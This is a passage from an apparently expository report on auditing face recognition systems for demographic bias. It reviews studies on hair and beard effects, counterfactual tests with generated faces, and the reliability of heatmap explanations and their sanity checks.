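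Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, found that women's false non-match rate went from higher than men's to lower once the pictures showed equal amounts of face. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, extended the work. They used software to mark which pixels in each picture showed face. Women's pictures showed less face, partly because hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces. The researchers blanked out the areas where women's pictures rarely showed face, then paired each woman's picture with the man's picture that had the most similar visible area. On the MORPH dataset, women's false non-match rate fell to men's level or slightly below it. In a set of Asian celebrity photographs from the web, the gap narrowed but did not close.

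Women's false match rate remained higher, and Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, offered a different explanation, that men look less alike on average because many have beards and some are bald. The 2021 comparison had not accounted for this.

The 2022 team removed pictures of bald or bearded people, then kept pairs of one woman and one man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. For African-Americans, the gap between women's and men's average stranger scores with ArcFace fell from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.13. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, women's rate would fall from about 6.6 times the men's to about 1.7 times.

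The result was weaker for white people. The distance fell only from 0.25 to 0.19 with ArcFace, though it fell further with a second network. Bhatta and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size without matching the hair. These averaged 0.24 for white people, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the drop could be partly luck. For African-Americans, they averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

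The matching also kept only about 4% of the African-American men's pictures and 2% of the white men's. In a hand check, the software that sorted the men recognised only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-Americans as clean-shaven. The remaining men may have been unusual in other ways, such as how evenly the light fell on their skin, so the exact percentages may not hold for men and women in general.

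Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, looked at beards alone. They trained software to outline facial hair and sorted pairs of strangers by how much of each picture it covered. With one threshold for each racial group, set to give about one false match per 10,000 comparisons overall, the rates per 10,000 were:

| Pair of strangers | African-American men | White men |
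|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| One clean-shaven, one with a large beard | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both with very large beards | 3.6 | 10.0 |

False matches were less likely when one face had a beard and more likely when both did. Among white men, the highest false match rate was about 26 times the lowest. The bearded and clean-shaven faces belong to different men, though, so age could explain part of the pattern if older men wear larger beards and men of similar age look alike. The effect also varies between groups. In *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), ArcFace's false match rate for Black men was almost twice as high when both had chin beards as when both were clean-shaven, but for another of the four groups of men it was slightly lower.

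More training data doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, compared networks trained on 120,000 to 12 million images. Accuracy improved for every combination of beards, but the differences between combinations grew. The differences also persisted in networks trained on 5,000 men with six clean-shaven and six bearded pictures each. They pasted real beards onto clean-shaven training pictures, lining them up with the chin and mouth. An auditor could use the same technique to make test pairs from real faces.

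### Tests with generated faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues studied programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, 2020). An earlier test on portraits of members of parliament had found that commercial programs made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But hair length in those portraits varied with skin colour, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair.

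To separate these cues, the researchers used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 generated faces for skin colour, hair length, gender and other attributes. From these ratings, the researchers worked out how to change the random numbers to alter one attribute while keeping the others roughly the same. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The project used about 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours and cost 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,000 in total.

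Balakrishnan's team trained two gender classifiers that made the same kind of errors on the parliamentary portraits as the commercial programs. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects. This is good evidence about those two classifiers, but the team did not test the commercial programs, and guessing gender is a different task from matching faces.

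In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan adapted the method to face matching. They started from 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of white, Black and East Asian appearance. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, which gave 10,200 images and 48,000 pairs. Generated people have no true identity, so nine raters judged whether each pair showed the same person, and their consensus served as the correct answer.

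Changing pose or expression affected the three networks tested more than changing age or lighting did. All three made the fewest errors on white faces, and one did worst on Black women when the pose changed. An error here means a disagreement with the raters, so this measure would be misleading if raters and networks both relied on hair. When the researchers removed the hair from the pictures, they found similar trends.

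For *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 images of artificial people from five ethnic groups, changing the lighting, pose or expression one at a time. They attributed 42% of the remaining gap between groups to lighting, whereas Liang and colleagues had found that lighting changes affected the groups fairly evenly, with one network as the main exception. The 42% figure deserves little weight because the paper doesn't show how it was derived. The paper's other numbers are also hard to reconcile. It lists ArcFace detection rates from 93.8% to 98.2%, a gap of 4.4 points, but reports a gap of 6.3.

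### Face shape or grooming?

A dispute over a classifier of sexual orientation shows how hard it is to identify a cue without changing it. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study of about 35,000 photographs from a dating website. They ran the photographs through a face recognition network and trained a classifier on the resulting templates. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. Wang and Kosinski argued that the classifier used both grooming and fixed features such as nose shape, and that this fitted a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth.

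Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell of Google and the psychologist Alexander Todorov replied that grooming, glasses and camera angle could explain the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their habits and appearance. The answers to seven yes-or-no questions, about things like eyeshadow, hair length and glasses, were enough to pick out the lesbian from a pair of women 70% of the time. They also argued that heterosexual men more often photograph themselves from below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, so a difference in camera angle could look like a difference in facial structure.

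The survey showed that information about grooming was enough to produce nearly the same accuracy for women, but it didn't show that the classifier used that information. John Leuner's 2019 replication came closer to a counterfactual test. His classifiers' predictions held up when people deliberately changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or head pose, which counts against the simplest version of the reply. But a classifier given only heavily blurred pictures still reached 63% for men and 72% for women, so fine details of facial structure weren't necessary either. Leuner left open how much of the signal came from facial structure and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

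### What else does an edit change?

The most practical objection to edited faces is that one edit can change several things. When Balakrishnan's team lengthened men's hair, the generator sometimes added a beard. When they made dark-skinned men look female, it tended to add earrings. The researchers could adjust for beards statistically because raters had scored them, but they couldn't do the same for earrings, which nobody had scored.

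Automatic checks catch only some of these problems. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed the apparent race and gender of people in real photographs and compared 480 pairs of the resulting images. The typical difference inside the face was about eight times the difference outside it. So the background stayed mostly the same, but this check can't show whether the jaw changed along with the skin.

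Generators also have their own biases. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight image generators and found that they produced more male-looking faces when the prompt asked for a negative emotion. An auditor who used them to test the effect of a frown could be comparing men with women. Editors may also work better on some groups than others. According to *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), earlier research had not examined this for edits such as adding a hat or changing hair colour. If an editor added natural-looking beards to white men but fake-looking ones to Black men, the test could show a racial difference that came from the editor.

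A set of faces with the right overall mix of attributes can still give the wrong error rate. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) points out that false matches depend on which attributes occur together in a pair. Suppose half the generated white men are clean-shaven and half have very large beards. At the rates in the beard table, random pairing would give about 3.0 false matches per 10,000 comparisons. If the generator always gave both men in a pair the same beard style, the rate would be 5.6.

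A deeper objection is that it is unclear what changing only a face's ethnicity or sex would mean. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) defines counterfactual fairness in the usual way: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with their other attributes unchanged. But darkening the skin alone may not change the ethnicity people see. Changing the eyes, nose and hair as well produces a different person, and a face matcher is supposed to give a different person a different score.

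Liang and colleagues found that their networks gave higher similarity scores to two strangers from the same demographic group than to two from different groups, and concluded that the networks use group membership as essential information. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the networks use some of the features the generator changes when it changes the group.

Auditors can best answer this objection by testing physical cues that can change without changing the person. People grow beards, cut their hair, put on glasses and stand in different light, so it is clear what changing each of these cues means. Skin tone is less straightforward, but an auditor can change the skin's colour without changing the face's shape. If the scores stay the same, the network doesn't use skin colour in those pictures, although it may still make more errors on dark-skinned people for other reasons.

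Auditors need to repeat narrow tests across groups and with cues combined, because the effect of one cue can depend on another. In the 2023 beard study, the false match rate for white men was about eight times as high when both men in a pair had very large beards as when both were clean-shaven. For African-American men, it was only 1.4 times as high. An auditor who tested beards only on African-American men could have missed the much larger effect among white men.

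## Can a heatmap show which part of a face decided a match?

A counterfactual test can only check a cue that the auditor has already thought of. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, can suggest where to look for others by colouring each part of a photograph according to how much that part influenced the output.

Researchers developed most heatmap methods for object classifiers, networks that score a picture against a fixed list of classes such as "dog" or "bicycle". The heatmap for "dog" marks the pixels that raised the dog score. A face matcher has no such list. It only produces a score by comparing two templates, usually of people who weren't in the training set. The same nose can raise the score against one photograph and lower it against another, so a heatmap from one face alone can't explain a match.

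In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) say that a heatmap should mark the regions the network treats as similar for a match, and those it treats as dissimilar for a non-match. For a search, they draw a map for each of the top few candidates.

Williford, May and Byrne (2020) propose adding a third image to the comparison in *Explainable Face Recognition*. Heatmaps of pairs almost always highlight the eyes and nose, so they reveal little about a particular match. The authors instead look for the regions that make a photograph match one person better than another who looks similar. Someone wrongly picked out by a search would have a similar question about why the system ranked them above everyone else in the database.

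### Covering parts of the face

Covering methods need only similarity scores. In *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, Mery and Morris hide one soft-edged spot of a photograph, record how far the score falls, and repeat across a grid. In their example, ArcFace gave two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles a score of 0.570. Removing one eye lowered the score to 0.423, while removing one ear lowered it only to 0.564, so the eye mattered much more.

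Hiding one spot at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other. If either eye is enough for a match, hiding one changes little. Mery and Morris therefore also remove the most important spot and search what is left for the next one. They also start with a black picture and add spots of the face. In the Biles example, the first spot they added, which raised the score most, was at the right of the mouth. They average the maps from these procedures because a region's importance depends on what else is visible.

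A method called RISE, designed for classifiers, instead covers many random places at once. Its formula for the importance of a pixel p is a weighted average:

importance(p) = [s₁m₁(p) + s₂m₂(p) + … + s_N m_N(p)] / [m₁(p) + m₂(p) + … + m_N(p)]

Here s₁ is the similarity score with the first mask, and m₁(p) is 1 if that mask leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it covers p. A pixel's importance is therefore the average score over all the masks that leave it visible.

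Take a face with four regions and six masks, each of which leaves two regions visible:

| Visible regions | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Eyes and nose | 0.40 |
| Eyes and mouth | 0.34 |
| Eyes and hair | 0.28 |
| Nose and mouth | 0.22 |
| Nose and hair | 0.16 |
| Mouth and hair | 0.10 |

The importance of the eyes is (0.40 + 0.34 + 0.28) / 3 = 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.26 for the nose, 0.22 for the mouth and 0.18 for the hair.

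In this example, the eyes add 0.26 to the score, the nose 0.14, the mouth 0.08 and the hair 0.02. The formula ranks these features in the right order. But it makes hair look more than half as important as the eyes, when hair adds only a thirteenth as much, because it also credits hair for whatever was visible beside it.

Lu and colleagues' method, CorrRISE, replaces the average with the correlation between a pixel's visibility and the score. It labels regions with positive correlations as similar and those with negative correlations as dissimilar. In the example, the correlations are 0.88 for the eyes, 0.10 for the nose, −0.29 for the mouth and −0.68 for the hair. The mouth and hair are labelled dissimilar even though both raise the score, because each mask shows exactly two regions, so showing the hair means hiding a more useful region.

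CorrRISE places ten square patches in every mask, which is a looser version of the same constraint. This may be one reason its maps often mark the background as dissimilar in pairs that match. An auditor can avoid the problem by deciding at random whether to cover each region, independently of the others.

Covering parts of a face works less well when two faces don't match, because the score is already close to zero and can't fall much further. Lu and colleagues partly solve this by pasting patches of one face onto the photograph of the other. The edited picture starts out almost identical to that photograph, and their similarity falls most when the patches cover areas where the two faces differ.

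False matches are easier to examine because their scores are high. In two cases where ArcFace wrongly matched different people, CorrRISE marked the nose and mouth as similar and found no strongly dissimilar region.

An auditor needs a system that returns scores and accepts many altered pictures. CorrRISE uses 1,000 masks for each photograph. If the auditor submits these pictures to a complete police system, covering an eye may also disturb the software that finds and aligns the face. Part of the drop in the score would then come from a badly placed crop.

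### Using the network's weights

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. One pass backwards through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so this is much faster than covering parts of the image. But gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, which produces speckled maps. They also describe the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole feature.

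Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, reduce the noise by starting from the template instead of the final score. Their method, FGGB, first makes a separate gradient map for each of the template's numbers, showing which pixels that number responds to. It rescales these maps to the same overall size, then adds them together, giving more weight to the numbers that contributed most to the match. For templates a and b of length 1 and a threshold t, the formula is

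importance(p) = G₁(p) × (a₁b₁ − t/512) + … + G₅₁₂(p) × (a₅₁₂b₅₁₂ − t/512)

where G₁(p) is the rescaled gradient of the first template number at pixel p, without its sign. Positive totals mark similar regions and negative totals mark dissimilar ones.

In the earlier example of two strangers with three-number templates, the products of their template numbers were 0.288, −0.288 and 0.410, and the threshold was 0.40. Subtracting a third of the threshold from each product gives weights of 0.155, −0.421 and 0.276. The third number, which tracked braids, has the largest positive weight, so the pixels it responds to would stand out as the most similar region. The three weights add up to 0.01, the amount by which the score exceeded the threshold.

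Each number in a real template is less closely tied to a single part of the face, so its map may cover much of the face. The weighted total can't separate cues that the template mixes together.

### Testing maps against a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which part of an ordinary photograph decided a match, so it is hard to tell a correct heatmap from one that only looks plausible. To solve this, Williford and colleagues made pictures for which the answer is known, in a test they call the inpainting game.

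The researchers took 561 photographs of 95 people and used software to make eight copies of each, repainting a different region every time, such as the nose, the eyebrows or the left half of the face. Each of the 4,488 copies shows a "doppelganger" who differs from the real person only in the repainted region. Each of the 3,648 test cases, or triplets, consists of two photographs of the same person and a doppelganger of that person. If a network matches the first photograph to the second and not to the doppelganger, the reason must lie in the repainted region.

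The researchers kept only triplets in which the network being tested treated the doppelganger as a different person. For one network, this left 543 of the 3,648 triplets, because changing a single feature left most of the repainted faces too close to the original to count as a different person.

To score a heatmap, the researchers replace the pixels it marks as important with pixels from a repainted version of the first photograph. The heatmap succeeds if this makes the network switch to the doppelganger. They also limit how many pixels the heatmap may mark outside the repainted region, because a map that marked everything would always succeed.

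Williford's team tested five methods, all of which require white-box access, on three networks. When methods could wrongly mark at most 1% of the unchanged pixels, the best one succeeded in 44% of cases. With a 5% limit, it succeeded in 82%. An older method, tested on the network that produced the 82% result, succeeded in 14% of cases at the 1% limit and 63% at the 5% limit. The 5% limit is generous, since a square of that area is more than a fifth as wide as the picture and could cover an eye.

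At the 1% limit, the best method's success rate on that network was 69% for noses, 63% for eyes and 72% for eyebrows. Its overall rate was 44%, so it must have done much worse on other regions, such as the cheeks or half the face. The game is therefore better evidence for maps that highlight a small feature than for those that highlight a broad area. Even for small features, an investigator who relied on one map would often be misled at the stricter limit.

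Lu and colleagues' newer benchmark uses ordinary photographs. Its Deletion test covers the pixels that a map ranks highest, then more and more of the picture, and measures the network's accuracy at each step. The result is the average accuracy over the whole process, so a lower figure means that the map found the important pixels sooner. The Insertion test adds pixels to a blank picture in the same order, and a higher figure is better. These are the results for ArcFace on LFW, a standard collection of web photographs, in per cent:

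| Method | Access needed | Deletion, matching pairs | Insertion, matching pairs | Deletion, non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted from classifiers | weights | 50.0 | 68.9 | not tested |
| RISE | scores | 34.5 | 82.8 | not tested |
| Mery's averaged covering maps | scores | 29.7 | 83.5 | not tested |
| CorrRISE | scores | 23.4 | 87.2 | 79.6 |
| CorrRISE with pasted patches | scores | 23.5 | 87.2 | 63.7 |
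| FGGB | weights | 25.7 | 84.4 | 45.0 |

An auditor with only scores can do at least as well as one with the weights on matching pairs, but the gradient method, which needs the weights, does far better on non-matching pairs. However, the Deletion test may favour methods like CorrRISE because it also works by covering pixels. Unlike the inpainting game, it has no known right answer to check a heatmap against. Whether heatmaps reflect a network's workings at all is a wider question.

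### Matchers that add up patches

Developers can build a network whose score comes in separate parts, instead of trying to explain a finished one. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) cut the usual face crop of 112 by 112 pixels into overlapping patches of 28 by 28 or 56 by 56. The network computes a template for each patch using only the pixels in that patch, then averages the patch templates to get the template for the whole face.

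Because of this averaging, the similarity of two faces is exactly a sum over pairs of patches:

similarity(A, B) = (sum of fᵢ · gⱼ over all patches i of A and j of B) / (|f₁ + … + f_K| × |g₁ + … + g_K|)

Here f₁ to f_K are the patch templates of face A, g₁ to g_K are those of face B, and fᵢ · gⱼ is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. With 28-pixel patches, K is 33, so the score has 33 × 33 = 1,089 parts. Adding up the parts that involve one patch gives its exact contribution to the score.

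This reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Over seven test sets, the 28-pixel version judged an average of 95.1% of pairs correctly, the same as an ArcFace network trained on the same data. The 56-pixel version reached 95.5%. On Hadrian, a test set with large differences in facial hair, it reached 95.8%, compared with ArcFace's 93.7%.

Comparing every patch with every other is important when faces are at different angles. In test sets that mix frontal and turned faces, only 20% to 24% of patches had their closest counterpart in the same position on the other photograph. An earlier version compared only patches in the same position, using a separate network for each position, and averaged 93.1% with 28-pixel patches.

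This also makes the explanation harder to interpret. A patch showing the left eye may contribute to the score because it resembles the right eye, or even a cheek, in the other photograph. The arithmetic is exact, but an investigator who sees only the patch totals won't know what the network compared each patch with.

Producing the breakdown along with the score takes little extra computing time. On an ordinary processor, a comparison with 28-pixel patches took 0.29 seconds, while a covering method called xFace took 61 seconds to draw a map for ArcFace. But an auditor can't use the design to explain a system that police already have, because the vendor would have to agree to replace the network. The design is more useful to a police force that is about to buy a system.

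### Where the marked pixels fall

*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) used photographs of 1,000 celebrities to produce gradient-based heatmaps for nine face recognition networks. Software then assigned every pixel to one of 19 regions. The table gives the range across the nine networks.

| Region | Share of all marked pixels | Share of the top 1% of pixels |
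|---|---|---|
| General face area, such as cheeks and forehead | 50.8–59.6% | 48.5–56.6% |
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% |
| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% |
| Background | 7.5–12.7% | 3.8–8.4% |
| Clothes | 1.1–2.1% | 0.7–1.2% |

The first column mostly reflects the size of each region, because these figures count pixels and the maps mark almost the whole face at least faintly. The second column is more informative. The nose's share of the top 1% is at least about twice its share of all marked pixels, while the shares of hair, background and clothes are smaller.

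Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked the maps by blacking out the top 1% of pixels. This lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 when the same number of random pixels were blacked out. So the marked pixels matter more than others, but the test doesn't confirm any region's exact share.

Hair has only a small share, and Williford and colleagues even report that none of the networks they examined used the hair or chin. These findings can be consistent with the evidence that hairstyles affect error rates, because hair also affects a match by covering the forehead and cheeks, and a heatmap may assign that effect to the skin beside it. Beards are also hard to trace because the software that Borsukiewicz's team used has no category for them, so it probably counts a beard as part of the face.

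The edges of a photograph can reveal a lot about who is in it. Ozturk and colleagues trained a network only on 28-pixel patches from the upper corners of the crop, which mostly show hair or background. It judged about 82% of LFW pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It scored only 56% on Hadrian and no better than chance on a test set with varied lighting. The LFW score may be higher because web photographs of the same person can share a hairstyle or setting. The results show that a network can use these cues on some collections, but not that an ordinary matcher does.

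An average across 1,000 people may also be a poor guide to one disputed match. For one of the celebrities, the nose's share of the top 1% ranged from 4% in one comparison to 44% in another. Williford and colleagues found that the map for a photograph changed depending on who the third person in the comparison was. Anyone challenging a match would therefore need maps of the actual images, ideally compared with several other people on the watchlist.

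### Similar maps, different error rates

Heatmaps have done little to explain why systems make more errors for some groups. Mery and Morris averaged the heatmaps of 100 face pairs for each of several groups, including Black women and white men. The averaged maps differed between the five matchers they tested, but hardly at all between the groups.

Fu and Damer (2022), in *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, also found that the average maps of four ethnic groups were almost identical, even though the same networks had widely different error rates across the groups. At one threshold, the larger of their two ArcFace networks had a false match rate of 0.36% for pairs of Asian people, nine times the 0.04% rate for pairs of white people.

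These findings are compatible, because the nose region can be equally important in two groups while the network tells noses apart less well in one of them. Fu and Damer did find that the maps varied more within some groups than others, and they report that this fits earlier studies of facial measurements. But pose, hair and lighting also make maps vary, so the link to facial structure is only suggestive.

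Methods that cover parts of a face can also create differences between groups. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues blacked out pixels, the scores of white and East Asian people fell the most. The researchers point out that black pixels contrast more with lighter skin, so at least part of the difference may come from the black patch. An auditor comparing groups should repeat the test with other replacements for the covered pixels, such as a blurred version of the same face.

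### A location is not a cue

If a heatmap marks the eyes, the network might be using the shape of the eyelids, the colour of the iris, eyeliner or the shadow of the brow. Covering the eyes removes all of these at once, so the score falls by the same amount whichever one the network uses. The auditor can separate them only by editing the photograph one cue at a time, such as by removing the eyeliner and then changing the colour of the iris. The heatmap shortens the list of edits worth trying.

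Some cues aren't confined to one part of the face. Skin tone is visible across the whole face, so if an auditor covers one cheek, the other cheek and the forehead still show it. A network could depend heavily on skin tone even if covering any single spot barely changed the score. Similarly, the distance between the eyes and the nose belongs to neither feature. A heatmap without a bright spot therefore isn't evidence that a network ignores skin tone or the proportions of the face.

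### Removing coarse or fine detail

An auditor can also test which spatial frequencies affect a match, rather than which locations. A mathematical procedure called the Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The broad waves, or low frequencies, carry the overall brightness and large areas of light and dark, while the fine waves carry sharp edges and skin texture. The auditor can remove one band of frequencies from both photographs, turn the results back into pictures and measure how much the similarity score changes, which requires access only to the model's scores.

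*Frequency Matters* applied the method to seven networks and 24,000 pairs of faces from four ethnic groups. Low frequencies mattered most for every network. In most of them, the lowest bands mattered more for African faces than for the other groups, and the highest bands mattered more for Asian faces.

The researchers also trained a network without any African faces. It was 80.3% accurate on pairs of African faces, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on all four groups, and the lowest frequencies became even more important for these pairs. This links the change in frequencies to a known gap in the training data but doesn't show that the change caused the errors.

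Frequency analysis can register a cue like skin tone, which a covering method would probably miss. But it can't identify skin tone as the cue, because the lowest band also contains the photograph's exposure, broad shadows and the general shape of the head. A face without its lowest frequencies also looks unlike anything in the training set, so part of the change in the score may be the network's response to an unfamiliar kind of image. If the lowest band matters much more for one group, the auditor can then test skin colour and lighting separately, changing one while keeping the other fixed.

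## When do heatmaps and written explanations mislead?

A heatmap that marks the eyes and nose looks right to most people because they also recognise each other by these features, but it would look just as right if the network had matched the faces by something else. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what influenced the output, even if it looks odd. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reviews 81 papers on biometric systems and points out that an explanation of a prediction doesn't directly show how the model reached it. An auditor therefore has to test the explanation as well as the network.

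### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a check that researchers still use. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. Randomizing all the weights destroys everything the network learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes can't depend on that learning.

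When every weight in the network was random, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks regions using one of the network's late layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without a neural network. Outlines often run along the features that people consider important, which helps such maps look plausible.

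Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as a blank picture gradually turns into the real one. After the researchers scrambled several of the model's layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily have missed this.

In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the shape of the digit.

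Recent work uses the scrambling check more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, because some of the input's structure can survive the scrambling and keep the similarity deceptively high. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as a complement to other tests because of its known shortcomings.

Cosine similarity can mislead in the same way. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from RISE, which averages scores over many random masks, had a cosine similarity close to 1 before and after scrambling, although their rankings of the patches became less alike. RISE's formula probably explains this. In the earlier example with four regions of a face, RISE gave importances of 0.34, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18. It would give all four regions the same importance if the network ignored them. The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.97, even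 though the second contains no information.

Comparing the highest-ranked patches is more informative than cosine similarity. For another kind of map in *qZACH-ViT*, the cosine similarity after scrambling was 0.963, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce.

A map can pass the check and still mark the wrong region, because the check tests only whether the map depends on the model's weights. The check also requires white-box access. An auditor without that access can run it on a public network such as ArcFace, but this tests the heatmap method, not the vendor's system.

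*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes this kind of explanation also report the result of at least one randomisation check, a measure of faithfulness, a measure of stability and any of the method's known failures that may apply. A regulator could ask the same of a vendor that submits heatmaps as evidence. A system's owner can shape its explanations, so a regulator should also obtain some independently.

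### False cues that nobody suspects

Auditors most need help finding cues they haven't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training data to test whether heatmaps provide this help. In one experiment, networks learned to judge bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag pasted onto the training pictures of the youngest group. To confirm that the networks used the tag, the researchers added it to pictures the networks had placed in other groups. This moved more than 85% of those pictures into the youngest group, but less than 10% for the comparison networks.

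The heatmaps marked the tag in test pictures that contained it, but in pictures without it they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network. This is unsurprising, since a heatmap can only mark what is in the picture.

The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the researchers scored how closely each map matched the tag's location, with 1 as a perfect match. Plain gradient maps averaged 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. A third cue, a blurred background, was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

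The lighting in a custody suite could cause a similar problem. Suppose one suite's lamps give every photograph a yellow cast, and a network scores two faces as more alike if both have it. Heatmaps of photographs from other suites would not reveal this, and those from that suite would probably miss it too, as they can miss skin tone. The auditor would have to suspect the lighting and then test for its effect by editing the photographs' colour.

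By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect false cues that were not known in advance, and proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation do this.

### What some heatmaps cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and for a baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of each feature's separate effect, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

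Completeness ties the map to the network's behaviour on the baseline, which may be very different from the photograph. For example, suppose a score depends only on the brightness of one patch, and is 0.10 when the patch is black (the baseline) and 0.40 at its brightness in the photograph. Any complete method must give the patch a contribution of 0.30, the difference between the two scores. One network's score might rise steadily with brightness, a second network's might peak just before the photograph's brightness and then fall, and a third's might level off. Making the patch slightly brighter would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged, but the contribution is 0.30 in all three cases.

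The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond if a feature of this photograph changed, for example whether it would rise, fall or change at all. If the user relies only on a complete and linear map, and the network could be any member of a reasonably flexible family, the guaranteed rate of correct detections can't exceed the rate of false alarms, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

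This worst-case result shows that a user can't rely on a SHAP map of a face network without knowing more about the network, but it doesn't prove that every such map is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on real data. On three collections of small pictures, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, as did plain gradients and two other methods that the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers tested the methods on single pixels, though, and maps of whole facial regions might do better.

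The theorem doesn't cover covering methods such as RISE, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that a mathematical account of when these are reliable is also missing. What it clearly leaves possible is asking the network directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. For one feature, n random changes will detect that the network is sensitive to it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

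Here δ is the largest change tested, ε is the smallest effect on the output that matters, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. This test never gives a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the probability is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five changes give a probability of 92%. For ten features that can change together, the researchers calculate that passing 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations.

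Narrow counterfactual tests take less effort than an open-ended search, which is a reason to prefer them. In practice, an auditor with black-box access won't know L, so the formula is only a guide to how the effort grows.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features tend to occur together, as long hair and earrings do, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. This is because equally good models can differ in which of two correlated features they rely on more. A ranking for one version of a face matcher may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both are equally accurate.

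### Covered faces are unfamiliar faces

The Deletion test can mislead because a face with black patches looks unlike anything the network was trained on. The network's output may fall because the picture is strange, even if the patches hid nothing important.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how a network that classifies breast scans responded when they covered patches of the scans in four different ways. They covered the patches either in order of their heatmap ranking or in random order. The table shows the network's average confidence over the whole process for two of the heatmap methods. A lower figure means confidence fell sooner.

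| How they covered the patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Removed from the computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, both heatmaps seem useless, because covering random patches lowers the network's confidence just as fast. With the last method, which makes the network skip the patches, the same heatmaps for the same network are clearly better than random.

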